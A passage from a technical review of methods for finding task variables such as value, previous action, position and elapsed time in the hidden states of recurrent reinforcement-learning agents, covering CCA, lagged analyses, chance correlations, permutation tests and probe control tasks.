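| Actions at earlier or later steps | The output layer computes only the current action |

The realised return has a ceiling below 1 whenever chance affects the rewards. The best possible prediction from the agent's history $\eta_t$ is the expected return given that history, so no function of the hidden state can correlate with the return $G_t$ at more than

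$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \eta_t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}}.$$

If half of the variance in returns is pure chance, the ceiling is 0.71. A correlation of 0.68 would then be close to perfect.

### How the previous action enters the hidden state

The previous action is also almost certain to be found in the hidden state when the agent receives it as input, but how it appears there depends on how the network combines it with its memory. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) compared several ways of combining the two in simple recurrent networks and GRUs, but did not test LSTMs.

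The common method is additive. The network appends the action to the observation, and each action then adds its own fixed vector $W_a a_{t-1}$ before the squashing function:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x o_t + W_h h_{t-1} + W_a a_{t-1} + b).$$

In the multiplicative method, each action has its own weight matrix, so the action determines how the network transforms its old memory:

$$h_t = \tanh\!\big(W^{(a_{t-1})}[o_t; h_{t-1}]\big).$$

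This takes many more parameters. For a network of the size used on Atari games, with 18 actions and 1,024 hidden units, Schlegel and colleagues report 38 million parameters, compared with 2 million.

An additive network will usually have a direction in its hidden activity that encodes the previous action, because each action shifts the activity the same way every time, but a multiplicative network need not have one. For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of ten positions, 36 degrees apart, and two hidden units hold the cosine and sine of its position. A clockwise step rotates this pair by 36 degrees, and a counter-clockwise step rotates it by the same angle in the opposite direction. If the agent moves at random, every position is equally likely after either action, so the canonical correlation between the hidden state and the previous action is 0, even though the action determined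 the whole update. The action can be recovered by comparing $h_{t-1}$ with $h_t$, but only through products of their entries, so linear CCA between the action and the two concatenated hidden states also gives a correlation of 0.

Schlegel and colleagues trained networks on such a ring, where only one of the ten positions looked different. A random policy moved the agent, and the network learned 20 predictions about when it would see the marked position. With about the same number of parameters, the multiplicative networks predicted best, and the additive ones did worst of those that received the action. The researchers plotted 1,000 hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. Both kinds of simple recurrent network separated the hidden states by previous action about equally well. The multiplicative network also formed clusters for the environment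 states. The additive network with median performance did not, so the previous action can be easy to find in a network that has failed to track its position.

The task also determines whether the action needs to be in the hidden state. In a version of Bakker's T-maze with a corridor of 10, all the networks had similar median success, though the GRU without action input did best. In a harder version, the agent has to turn and step forward, so what it sees depends on the direction it faces. There, networks without action input failed to learn, the additive ones did not learn within 300,000 steps, and the multiplicative ones did best.

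### Choice and value on a restless bandit

In a restless bandit task, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options whose payoffs drift over time. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained and compared 24 network designs on four-option bandits. The best was an LSTM trained with an actor-critic algorithm, with noise on its hidden units that grew with the change in their activity from one trial to the next. Its only inputs were the previous action and reward. It performed about as well as 31 human participants on the same 300-trial task.

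The first three principal components accounted for an average of 73% of the variance in hidden activity. In this space, the activity formed one cluster per chosen option. The clusters overlapped more when the value estimate was low, and the agent mostly switched options in the region of overlap. A classifier that predicted the choice from the hidden activity was right on 99.6% of trials where the agent repeated its last choice and 70.2% of trials where it switched, compared with 25% by chance.

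The 99.6% accuracy on repeats is weak evidence because the previous action is an input. A classifier that only found the copy of that input would score 100% on repeats and 0% on switches, which made up only about 15% of trials. The 70.2% accuracy on switches is more informative because it shows that the hidden state contains the new choice before the agent makes it. The baseline for switches should arguably be 33%, the score from guessing among the three other options, but 70.2% is far above that too.

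Tuzsus and colleagues interpret the drop on switch trials as a disruption of choice signals, similar to one reported in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, but there are simpler possible causes. Repeat trials dominate the classifier's fit because they are the majority. If the agent samples its actions, its choices are also harder to predict when its action probabilities are more even. For example, if its most likely action has a probability of 0.7 on switch trials, no classifier can be expected to do much better than 70% on them. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with the agent's own action probabilities would settle whether sampling contributes to the drop.

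They also found a direction in the hidden activity that predicts the value estimate. Projections onto it correlated at 0.97 with the previous reward, so regressing out that single input would remove 94% of their variance. This is reasonable for a critic, because the last reward is a good guide to the next when payoffs drift slowly and the agent usually repeats its choice. But the projections show little sign of value built up over many trials. The value direction also correlated at −0.80 with a direction that predicts switching. Both may largely reflect the last reward, so their correlation does not show that the value estimate influences the choice.

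### Whether a separate actor contains value

When actor and critic have separate networks, finding value in the actor would be a discovery. Whether to expect it depends on the task. Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the actor does not need value. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It gets a larger reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The best policy depends only on whether the current part is defective. The value under that policy depends on how many parts are left to inspect. If each correct decision earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three, whether or not the current part is defective. An actor could therefore be optimal without any information about value, and information about value alone would not be enough to choose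 correctly.

Some tasks require something like value. Song et al. (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained networks of modified GRU units on several tasks from neuroscience. A decision network chose the actions, and a separate value network received the decision network's activity and the chosen actions and predicted the future reward. The value network acted as a critic and was used only to help with learning. Training without it sometimes succeeded but was much less reliable. Because the value network has a linear output layer, CCA would find a perfect correlation between its hidden state and the value estimate, even though removing the network after training would not change the agent's behaviour.

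In one of their tasks, the network had to report which of two noisy signals was stronger, left or right. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that the answer is "right". The sign of $\ell$ is enough to choose, while the expected reward is the probability of being correct,

$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|\ell|}}.$$

If a single unit holds $\ell$, and left and right trials are equally common, its correlation with $V$ is 0 even though it determines $V$ completely. If one unit responds to evidence for "right", another responds to evidence for "left", and each is otherwise zero, their sum is $|\ell|$, which rises and falls with $V$. Linear CCA would therefore find value in the second network but not in the first. The units that Song et al. used can't go below zero, which favours the second arrangement. They also report that some of the simpler tasks could be learned almost as quickly when value was estimated from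 a weighted sum of the decision network's activity and the chosen actions. This would make sense if value was already close to linear in that activity, although even a rough estimate may be enough to help learning.

In another version, the network could sometimes choose a sure reward worth 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer. The best policy is to take the sure option whenever the probability of being correct is below 0.7, so the decision network needs the size of $\ell$ as well as its sign. The trained network chose the sure option more often when the evidence was weak or brief. It was also more accurate on trials where it declined the sure option than on trials that did not offer one. The decision network should therefore show a much stronger trace of value in this task than in the version without a sure option, and comparing the two would be a useful check on the method.

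Information about returns rose by 37% in the separate actor, which is surprising if actors don't need value. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the data. The critic's estimates enter the actor's training signal, so the critic can steer the policy towards situations whose observations reveal more about the return. Separating the networks did not significantly change the ratio of information about returns in the actor's features to that in its observations, so the actor was receiving more information about value without getting better at extracting it. These agents had no memory, but the same thing could happen in a recurrent agent, so a CCA between its observations and value is needed as a baseline.

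The critic's features also contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was playing than the shared network's features, while the actor's contained 20% less. Some levels offer more reward than others, so a critic can predict returns partly by recognising the level. Testing the canonical directions on levels unseen in training would show how much of the correlation with value depends on recognising the level. Some algorithms, such as phasic policy gradient, also train the actor to predict value through an extra output, so the actor encodes value by design. If that output is linear, the correlation with value is again guaranteed.

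Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in agents that play the video game Pong. The agents had convolutional networks without memory, and the researchers mainly studied one agent with separate actor and critic networks. They trained their probe without value labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They gave the network each position from both players' viewpoints and trained the probe to produce opposite outputs, with an extra loss term to stop it from always outputting zero.

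The probe found something like value in the last layer of the critic. In the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both also reverse when the players swap viewpoints, so they satisfy the training rule as well as value does. A supervised probe trained on the critic's outputs did find value in the actor. Dumas and colleagues describe the project as an initial exploration, and they did not measure how closely any probe matched the value estimate or the actual return. The agent's value estimates were poor, staying mostly even until the ball had passed the paddle, so a supervised probe could have reproduced much of that pattern by detecting a missed ball. One reader suggested using artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance, to see whether the probe behaves like expected reward.

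### Telling value from distance

That suggestion amounts to changing one variable while holding the others fixed, and a short corridor shows why correlations alone can't replace it. The corridor has ten squares, at distances 0 to 9 from the end. The move from the last square earns a reward of 1, all other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. At distance $d$, the value is

$$V(d) = 0.9^d,$$

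which falls from 1 on the last square to 0.39 on the first. Over the ten squares, value and distance correlate at −0.99, so the two are as hard to tell apart as value and square number were in the T-maze.

Suppose the reward is now 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the agent sees a cue to its size at the start of each episode. At distance 5, the value is 0.59 with the smaller reward and 1.18 with the larger. A unit that tracks value will therefore double its activity when the reward doubles, apart from any constant offset, while a unit that tracks distance will not change. Over all 20 combinations of distance and reward, the correlation between value and distance weakens to −0.65. The agent must have been trained with both rewards and be able to tell them apart; otherwise, its value estimate may not change with the reward.

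The new design also makes it possible for the agent to store the distance in one unit and the reward size in another, without ever computing value in its hidden state. The table compares the three kinds of hidden state. For the last column, we give each distance its own zero-one indicator variable and regress these variables out of both the hidden activity and the value.

| Hidden state contains | Correlation with value, one reward size | Two reward sizes | Two sizes, distance regressed out |
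|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.99 | 0.65 | No variance left |
| Distance and reward size, in separate units | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the size of the reward lets us rule out a hidden state that contains only distance, but it barely distinguishes a unit that tracks value from separate units for distance and reward size. To separate these, we also have to regress out reward size. The remaining variance in value comes from the reward's effect shrinking with distance, as the gap between the two kinds of episode falls from 1 on the last square to 0.39 on the first. Separate units for distance and reward size have no variance left after the regression, while a unit that tracks value still has a correlation of 1 with the remainder. The remainder is only 4.7% of the variance in value, so the test needs clean data. A longer corridor raises this share, to 8.8%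 with 30 squares.

The distinction may matter less for how the agent works than for how we interpret it. The logarithm of the value is $\log R + d\log 0.9$, where $R$ is the reward, so a weighted sum of the two separate units gives it exactly. A later layer could use that sum to rank situations by value even if no unit tracks value itself.

Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, ran an experiment of this kind in which artificial agents and mice had to steer an object to a reward zone in the middle of a square arena. The value of a position was the expected discount until the reward, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-t}]$, where $T$ is the step at which the object arrives, so value and time to the reward were as hard to separate as in the corridor. The artificial agents were actor-critic networks,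 and the main text mentions no recurrent layers.

Across 1,620 network designs, the best-performing agents had many units whose activity across the arena matched the value map, and many whose activity matched the policy. The fractions of both kinds of unit were highest in deep networks that the actor and critic shared. In the mice, 22.9% of the cortical neurons that responded to the object's position passed the test for value, but 17.9% would have passed by chance if their preferred positions had been spread evenly over the arena. If a neuron responds to the object near the centre, its activity will often resemble the value map even if it doesn't encode value, so a count of "value neurons" needs a baseline like this one.

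The researchers then divided the reward zone into a large-reward half and a small-reward half, which gave the mice 10 and 1 microlitres of water. In both agents and mice, the preferred positions shifted towards the side with the larger reward, which a fixed code for distance to the zone can't explain. The shift doesn't show that individual units track value, because a network might also devote more position units to the part of the arena where precise control earns the most reward. Silencing units that matched the value map made the agents perform worse, but those units also carry information about position, which the actor needs.

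### Telling value from the preferred action

Value and the preferred action can be just as hard to separate. Suppose the agent sees one offer on the left and one on the right, and later goes to the larger one. If the left offer is always 1 and the right offer is 0 or 2, the value (ignoring discounting) is 1 whenever the agent prefers left and 2 whenever it prefers right. Value and preferred action then correlate perfectly, so no analysis of these episodes can separate them.

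Adding the same amount to both offers changes the value without changing the preferred action, and swapping the offers does the reverse. Four equally frequent pairs achieve both:

| Left offer | Right offer | Value | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Right |

Value and action are now uncorrelated, so a unit that tracks one of them has a correlation of 0 with the other. But a network that stores only the two offers would still score 1 on both. The right offer minus the left gives the action, and half their sum, plus one half, gives the value. Both formulas hold only because the offers always differ by exactly 1. If the design uses all twelve unequal pairs of offers from 0 to 3, value and action remain uncorrelated, but a network that stores only the offers scores 0.87 for value and 0.91 for action. A network with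 units for value and action still scores 1 on both.

Suhaimi and colleagues also separated the two by disconnecting the object from the agent's controls and moving it at random. The number of value units fell moderately, while the policy units almost disappeared. The object was still moving, so the policy units had not simply been responding to its motion.

All these quantities appeared in the value network of Song et al., which was trained on a task from monkey experiments. The task was to choose between amounts of two juices, A and B, with one unit of A worth 2.2 units of B. About 60% of the network's active units followed the value of one of the offers, 20% the value of the chosen offer, and 20% the choice alone. The choice units are expected, because the value network receives the chosen action as input. The offer units are also ambiguous, because the value of an offer of A is its amount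 multiplied by a constant, so a unit that only registers the amount would look the same. The chosen-value units are stronger evidence that the network represents value, because chosen value puts both juices on one scale. Song et al. also trained a network with one unit of A worth 4.1 units of B. If the chosen-value units track value, their response to a unit of A, relative to a unit of B, should be nearly twice as large in that network, even though the offers are the same.

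## Following a variable over time

Memory connects earlier events with later actions, so it is often useful to compare the hidden state at one step with a task variable at another. In lagged CCA, we pair each hidden state $h_t$ with the task variables $k$ steps away and compute a canonical correlation for each lag $k$:

$$\rho(k) = \max_{w,u}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top h_t,\; u^\top y_{t+k}\big).$$

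Negative lags refer to the past and positive lags to the future. A plot of $\rho(k)$ against $k$ depends partly on how predictable the environment is, and two signals that change slowly can correlate by chance, so the plot doesn't by itself show how far back the agent remembers or how far ahead it plans.

### Lags and predictability

Both members of a pair must come from the same episode, so the available pairs change with the lag. In the 51-step T-maze, a lag of +30 leaves only the hidden states from the first 21 steps of each episode, while a lag of 0 uses all 51. The two correlations may differ for that reason alone. For lags between −10 and +10, we can avoid this by using only the hidden states from steps 11 to 41.

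Predictability is harder to deal with. Suppose a hidden state contains the agent's current position and nothing else. Positions on neighbouring steps correlate at 0.99, and this correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. Then

$$\rho(k) = 0.99^{|k|},$$

which is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.37 at 100, in both directions. This agent remembers no earlier position and plans no later one, but the curve seems to show long memory and long planning. We should therefore compare it with the curve we get by using the true current position in place of the hidden state. We can also regress the current position out of both sides, which in this example leaves nothing in the hidden state. If the agent tends to keep moving the same way, its current direction of travel should go into the regression too.

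Future actions raise a similar problem. In the T-maze, the cue determines the turn at the junction, so a memory cell that holds the cue correlates perfectly with an action 30 steps later. To distinguish a stored cue from a stored turn, we could change the task so that a signal halfway along the corridor reverses the correct turn in half of the episodes. If we code the cue, the signal and the turn as +1 or −1, the turn is the product of the other two. After the signal, the hidden state has a canonical correlation of 0 with the coming turn if the agent stores the cue and the signal in separate units, and 1 if it has already worked out and stored the turn.

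### Stable and changing codes

A network can also keep a variable while changing which units encode it. To study this, we line up the episodes by step and give each step $\tau$ its own matrix $H_\tau$, with one row per episode. For a target $y$ that stays the same throughout an episode, such as the cue, we fit a direction $w_\tau$ at one step and test it at another:

$$C(\tau,\tau') = \mathrm{corr}\big(H_{\tau'}\,w_\tau,\; y\big).$$

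The diagonal entries, where $\tau=\tau'$, come from refitting at every step. The other entries show whether a direction fitted at one step still works at another, and they can be negative. With several task variables, the task weights $u_\tau$ have to stay fixed as well. We can also fit one direction to the rows from all steps together. The table gives the results for three ways of holding a cue of +1 or −1 over 40 steps.

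| How the network holds the cue | Refitted at each step | Fitted at one step, tested 20 steps later | One direction for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed along a chain of 40 units, one per step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In two units, as a pattern that rotates by 9 degrees per step | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Refitting gives a perfect score in every row, which shows that the information is present but not that the code is stable. In the chain, a direction fitted at one step puts its weight on the unit active at that step, which is silent 20 steps later. (In noiseless data the silent units' weights are arbitrary, but a little noise or ridge regularisation brings them close to zero.) The sum of all 40 units still equals the cue at every step, so a single direction can work throughout even if transfer between two steps fails.

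The rotating pattern has no such direction, because after 20 steps it has turned by 180 degrees and its sign is reversed. A linear output layer with fixed weights could use the cue at any time in the first two networks, but in the third it would give the wrong cue half of the time. Fitting one direction to all steps is therefore informative for variables that the agent needs throughout an episode.

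Real networks can mix these types. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from two monkeys that had to keep a value in mind between a stimulus and its outcome. The recorded activity represented value partly in a way that stayed the same over time and partly in ways specific to particular moments. In an agent with such a mixture, we expect a direction fitted at one step to work at other steps, but less well than one refitted at those steps.

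### Comparing the hidden state with itself

CCA can also compare hidden states at different steps without any task variable. Morcos and colleagues first tried this on a simulated network that receives no input and only rotates its hidden state. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting states and compared each step with the final step. All steps were equivalent under CCA, but not under two common distance measures, cosine and Euclidean distance.

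CCA works here because it fits new directions for each pair of steps. A score of 1 means that each hidden state is a linear function of the other, which is also true of the rotating cue in the table. The same output weights may still not work at both steps.

In Morcos and colleagues' LSTM language models, which have no actions or rewards, the hidden state had low similarity to its final-step state until late in a 20-step sequence of new words. They suggested that the hidden state varies nonlinearly, but a linear memory also loses similarity as new inputs replace old ones. If a unit keeps 90% of its previous value and adds an independent input at every step, its values 19 steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14.

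Similarity stayed high when one input was repeated after a few different words, but fell markedly when the repetition began after many, so how the hidden state changed depended on what the network had already read. If the same is true of agents, a direction fitted early in an episode may fail to track its variable later, even where the observation doesn't change, such as along the T-maze corridor.

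### Past and future positions in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied lagged decoding to agents with a layer of 512 GRU units. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid in which the agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares. For each lag, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point from its hidden state. The regressions predicted position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

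These agents also had an extra output trained to report their current position. When the researchers removed it, decoding accuracy fell to chance. Training this output had therefore put position into the hidden state directly, and reward alone was apparently not enough to make position linearly decodable. Agents without the extra output did worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

The researchers interpret the predictions of future positions as support for planning, but knowing the current position may be enough to make them. Their chance level came from the agent's average displacement. A stricter baseline would predict the future position from the true current position and direction of travel. They also could not reliably decode positions relative to the agent. A future position relative to the agent is the movement it is about to make, which is the information a plan would add to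 its current position. The failure is not conclusive, because relative position also depends on which way the agent is facing, which may make it harder for a linear decoder to recover.

The regressions for past and future positions put weight on overlapping groups of units, with less overlap at longer lags. These weights are extraction filters in Haufe's sense, so the smaller overlap at longer lags does not show that separate units hold the past and the future.

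Other agents learn their position without an extra output, perhaps because they need it for their task. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes recurrent agents that sense only their own movement and have to reach a given point. They succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments, used memories of about 1,000 steps, and took shortcuts. Maps of the environment emerged in their memory, although nothing in the design favoured them. A blind agent can know its position only by adding up its movements, so a position decoded from its memory can't be a copy of the current view. A ForageWorld agent can also use what it sees nearby.

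### Counters and oscillations

Two studies of LSTM agents that measure time found very different activity. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce an interval. A "Ready" cue and a "Set" cue appear 10 to 100 frames apart, and the agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. The first principal component of the 128 LSTM cell states rose steadily after the first cue, then fell after the second, reaching its starting level when the agent had waited long enough.

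This counter shows why the phases of a task need separate analyses. In the first phase, the activity follows the time since the "Ready" cue, and in the second it follows the time left to wait. If all trials have the same interval and the counter is perfectly regular, the activity's correlation with the time since the latest cue is 1 in the first phase and −1 in the second, so pooling the two phases gives 0.

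Agents without recurrence also learned the task, though less accurately. They moved their gaze along a fixed path and used its position as a clock. Their hidden activity varied with elapsed time too, because the view changed as the gaze moved. An agent whose LSTM kept its random starting weights learned as well as the fully trained one, so an untrained control is needed here too.

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports oscillations in a similar task. The agent watched a video and had to choose the action "Interval" on every fourth frame. Its actor had its own layer of 256 LSTM units. The first principal component of the hidden state, which accounted for 56% of the variance, repeated every four steps. Units with large output weights for "Interval" oscillated the most.

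Much of this follows from the task. A linear layer computes the action from the hidden state, so some weighted sum of the units has to rise on every fourth step. A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then resets would also produce a strong oscillation, with 80% of its variance at a frequency of one cycle per four steps. The study's Fourier analysis can't distinguish such a counter from other kinds of oscillator. Testing a single agent on several intervals would help distinguish them. Pednekar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each interval, whereas the agent of Deverett and colleagues could reproduce intervals it had never trained on, which is easy with a counter. One of the two studies also examined the cell state, and the other the hidden state.

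Pednekar and colleagues provide better evidence that the agent keeps time internally. An agent trained on ordinary video earned the full reward on a blank one, and the oscillations continued. With a constant input, any change in the hidden state must come from the recurrent layer, so regressing out the input is unnecessary.

### How slow signals correlate by chance

Time-keeping signals, positions and value estimates usually change little from one step to the next. In a rollout, thousands of steps may therefore provide little independent evidence about how two such signals are related. If the signals are unrelated and have autocorrelations $r_h(k)$ and $r_y(k)$ at lag $k$, the variance of their measured correlation over $N$ steps is approximately

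$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} r_h(k)\,r_y(k).$$

For independent steps, the sum is 1. Now suppose both signals are first-order autoregressive, meaning that each value is a fixed multiple $a$ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Their autocorrelations are $a^{|k|}$, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{1+a^2}{1-a^2} = \frac{1.9801}{0.0199} \approx 100 \quad\text{for } a=0.99.$$

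For two slowly changing signals, 10,000 steps can carry only about as much evidence on their correlation as 100 independent samples. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the significance threshold of a test that assumes independent steps is ±0.02. If the signals are unrelated, the test gives a false positive about 84% of the time. Longer recordings don't lower this rate, because the threshold shrinks as fast as the chance correlations do.

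CCA makes this worse by searching over many units. If 128 units drift independently in this way and the target is unrelated but equally slow, an approximate calculation gives an expected $R^2$ of about 0.65 over 10,000 steps. That is a chance correlation of about 0.8, even though the data set has almost 80 rows per unit. The formula for independent samples would give an $R^2$ of 0.013.

Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in real data. According to The Transmitter, Guido Meijer reported in 2021, as satire, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, questioned the more widely accepted finding, reported in many studies, that some neurons in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, have firing that follows the expected reward of one particular action.

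Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with action values from an unrelated simulated learner. The standard regression test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value as such, so it could not distinguish the two groups. Real neurons from unrelated experiments also passed the test, including 36% of those from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of trial blocks did not reduce the error.

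They then compared each neuron's fit to the action values from its own session with its fit to those from other sessions. Only about 10% of the random neurons passed this test, as expected by chance, compared with 29% of the true action-value neurons. In one published set of recordings from the basal ganglia, the share of neurons identified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. This drop doesn't settle whether the striatum encodes action values, because the stricter test also misses many real action-value neurons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) later supported the existence of such signals.

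Swapping sessions can't separate action values from choice probability, because choice probability really is related to the values that an analyst would fit to the same session. In another simulation, the learner adjusted its choice probabilities directly, without computing values. Among the neurons that encoded choice probability, the standard test still classified 38% as action-value neurons.

### Splitting and swapping episodes

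Testing on held-out data does not help if the test steps are too close in time to the fitting steps. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated 10 slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated behavioural variable, either a block label that switched between 0 and 1 or a continuous signal that drifted like the neurons. The table shows how often the neurons appeared to improve predictions on held-out trials.

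| Held-out trials | Block label | Continuous signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Consecutive blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Always later than the fitting trials | 1% | 61% |

Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relation that holds across repeats of an experiment, with the same prediction weights each time. Brain researchers often can't record the same neurons again, but an artificial agent has the same units in every episode, so we can fit the canonical directions on some episodes and test them on others. If the episodes are independent, chance matches between two drifting signals will not carry over to the test episodes.

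In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the rest. Harris's results show that such a split can be unreliable within a single session. This case warrants more confidence because each decoder had to work across many episodes, and because the same analysis found nothing in agents without the position output, whose activity presumably also changed slowly. Holding out whole episodes would still be a better test.

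Testing on held-out episodes does not remove trends that all episodes share. In error-free episodes of the T-maze, a unit that only counts steps predicts position perfectly in every new episode. To detect this, we can swap the targets between episodes, keeping the steps in order, and repeat the analysis, including the fit. Position is the same function of the step in every episode, so the correlation stays at 1 after swapping. This means that the hidden state contains nothing about position that is specific to the episode. If the unit stores the goal's side instead, swapping the sides removes the correlation.

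Harris calls this test session permutation. He says it needs at least five sessions, which have 120 possible orders, and a simulator can easily provide thousands of episodes. The episodes must come from the same agent under the same conditions. If we mix well-trained and poorly trained agents, activity and returns may vary together across agents, and the test will detect that relationship. If episodes differ in length, we also need to account for that, for instance by swapping only between episodes of similar length. If we report the lag with the highest correlation, we must also pick the best lag in each swapped data set.

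Circular shifting is a popular alternative when there is only one long recording. It moves a piece from the end of one series to its beginning and compares the original correlation with those obtained after shifting. The method assumes that a shifted series is as likely to occur as the original, which is usually false because the join creates a jump. In the T-maze, shifting the 51 positions by 25 gives a sequence that runs from square 26 to 51 and then jumps back to square 1. This lowers the step counter's correlation with position from 1 to −0.5. The unshifted correlation is the highest of all 51 shifts, so the relation is judged significant ($p = 0.02$), while swapping episodes correctly shows nothing specific to the episode. Circular shifts also produced far too many false positives in Harris's simulations.

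The linear shift method avoids the join by comparing the middle section of one series with sections of the other that start earlier or later. It assumes that at least one series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. A short episode with a fixed beginning and end rarely meets this condition, but a long continuing task may. In Harris's simulations, the conservative version of the test gave false positives in less than 3% of cases and detected 89% to 100% of real relations.

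Some task variables, such as the drifting payoffs in a restless bandit, are random and independent of the agent's behaviour. For these, we can generate many new series from the same rules and test whether the hidden state predicts the real series better than the simulated ones. Harris found this method the most reliable. Without changes, it does not work for a position or an observation that depends on the agent's earlier actions. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier behaviour.

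The input-orthogonalised analysis needs a different test as well. The inputs are related to both the hidden state and the task variable, so swapping the targets alone would also break their relation to the inputs. Harris describes an approximate test that compares $E$ episodes of equal length. For episode $i$, it computes

$$G_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\Big[\rho\big(Y_i;\,P_{ij}H_i\big) - \rho\big(Y_j;\,P_{ij}H_i\big)\Big],$$

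where $P_{ij}$ removes everything that the inputs of episodes $i$ and $j$ can linearly explain, and $\rho$ can be any measure of association. If the hidden state has no relation to the target beyond the inputs, the values of $G_i$ average to zero, which a t-test can check as long as their distribution is roughly symmetric. The test requires long episodes. With 64 input columns, $P_{ij}$ removes up to 128 dimensions, so an episode of 100 steps could have nothing left.

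Episodes recorded from one trained agent describe only that agent, and training again from another random seed may produce a network that solves the task differently. The hidden units of two agents don't correspond, so we can't average their canonical directions, but we can compare their correlation curves over lags. Each seed then counts as one observation. If we train five agents and all of them score higher than their own untrained controls, the probability of this happening by chance is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, regardless of how many steps each rollout contains.

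## Why a decodable variable may not be used

Tests on held-out and swapped episodes can establish that the hidden state really does correlate with a task variable. They leave open whether the agent does anything with that variable. The argument from correlation to computation has four steps:

1. An analyst can decode the variable from the hidden state.
2. The hidden state therefore carries information about it.
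3. The policy therefore uses that information.
4. The policy therefore computes with this variable, and not with something correlated with it.

Decodability is a matter of sound statistics, such as having enough independent episodes. The move from decodability to information is then almost safe. A prediction $\hat y$ that a probe computes from $h$ can't contain more information about $y$ than $h$ does:

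$$I(h;y) \ge I(\hat y;y).$$

Information about a variable in the hidden state is only weak evidence that the network computed that variable. A photograph of a chessboard contains all the information needed to find the best move, but the camera has not found it. If a probe succeeds, either the network or the probe may have computed the variable.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to distinguish what a representation encodes from what a probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the first LSTM layer of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they also assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag normally occurs, and used the same tag every time the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these random tags, so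 a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

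We can build a similar control for CCA in the 50-step T-maze by shuffling the values among the 51 squares once and using the shuffled values in every episode. If a single unit tracks value, its correlation is 1 with the real values and typically about 0.1 with the shuffled ones. If the hidden state instead has 51 units, each active on only one square, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any function of the square, so CCA gives 1 for both sets of values. The perfect score for value then shows only that the hidden state identifies the square. But a linear critic could still read value from these units, so low selectivity doesn't show that the agent lacks access to value.

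Later work criticised control tasks on related grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. It would rank as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other test pointed to the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the representation itself, and the 51-unit code shows how they can be.

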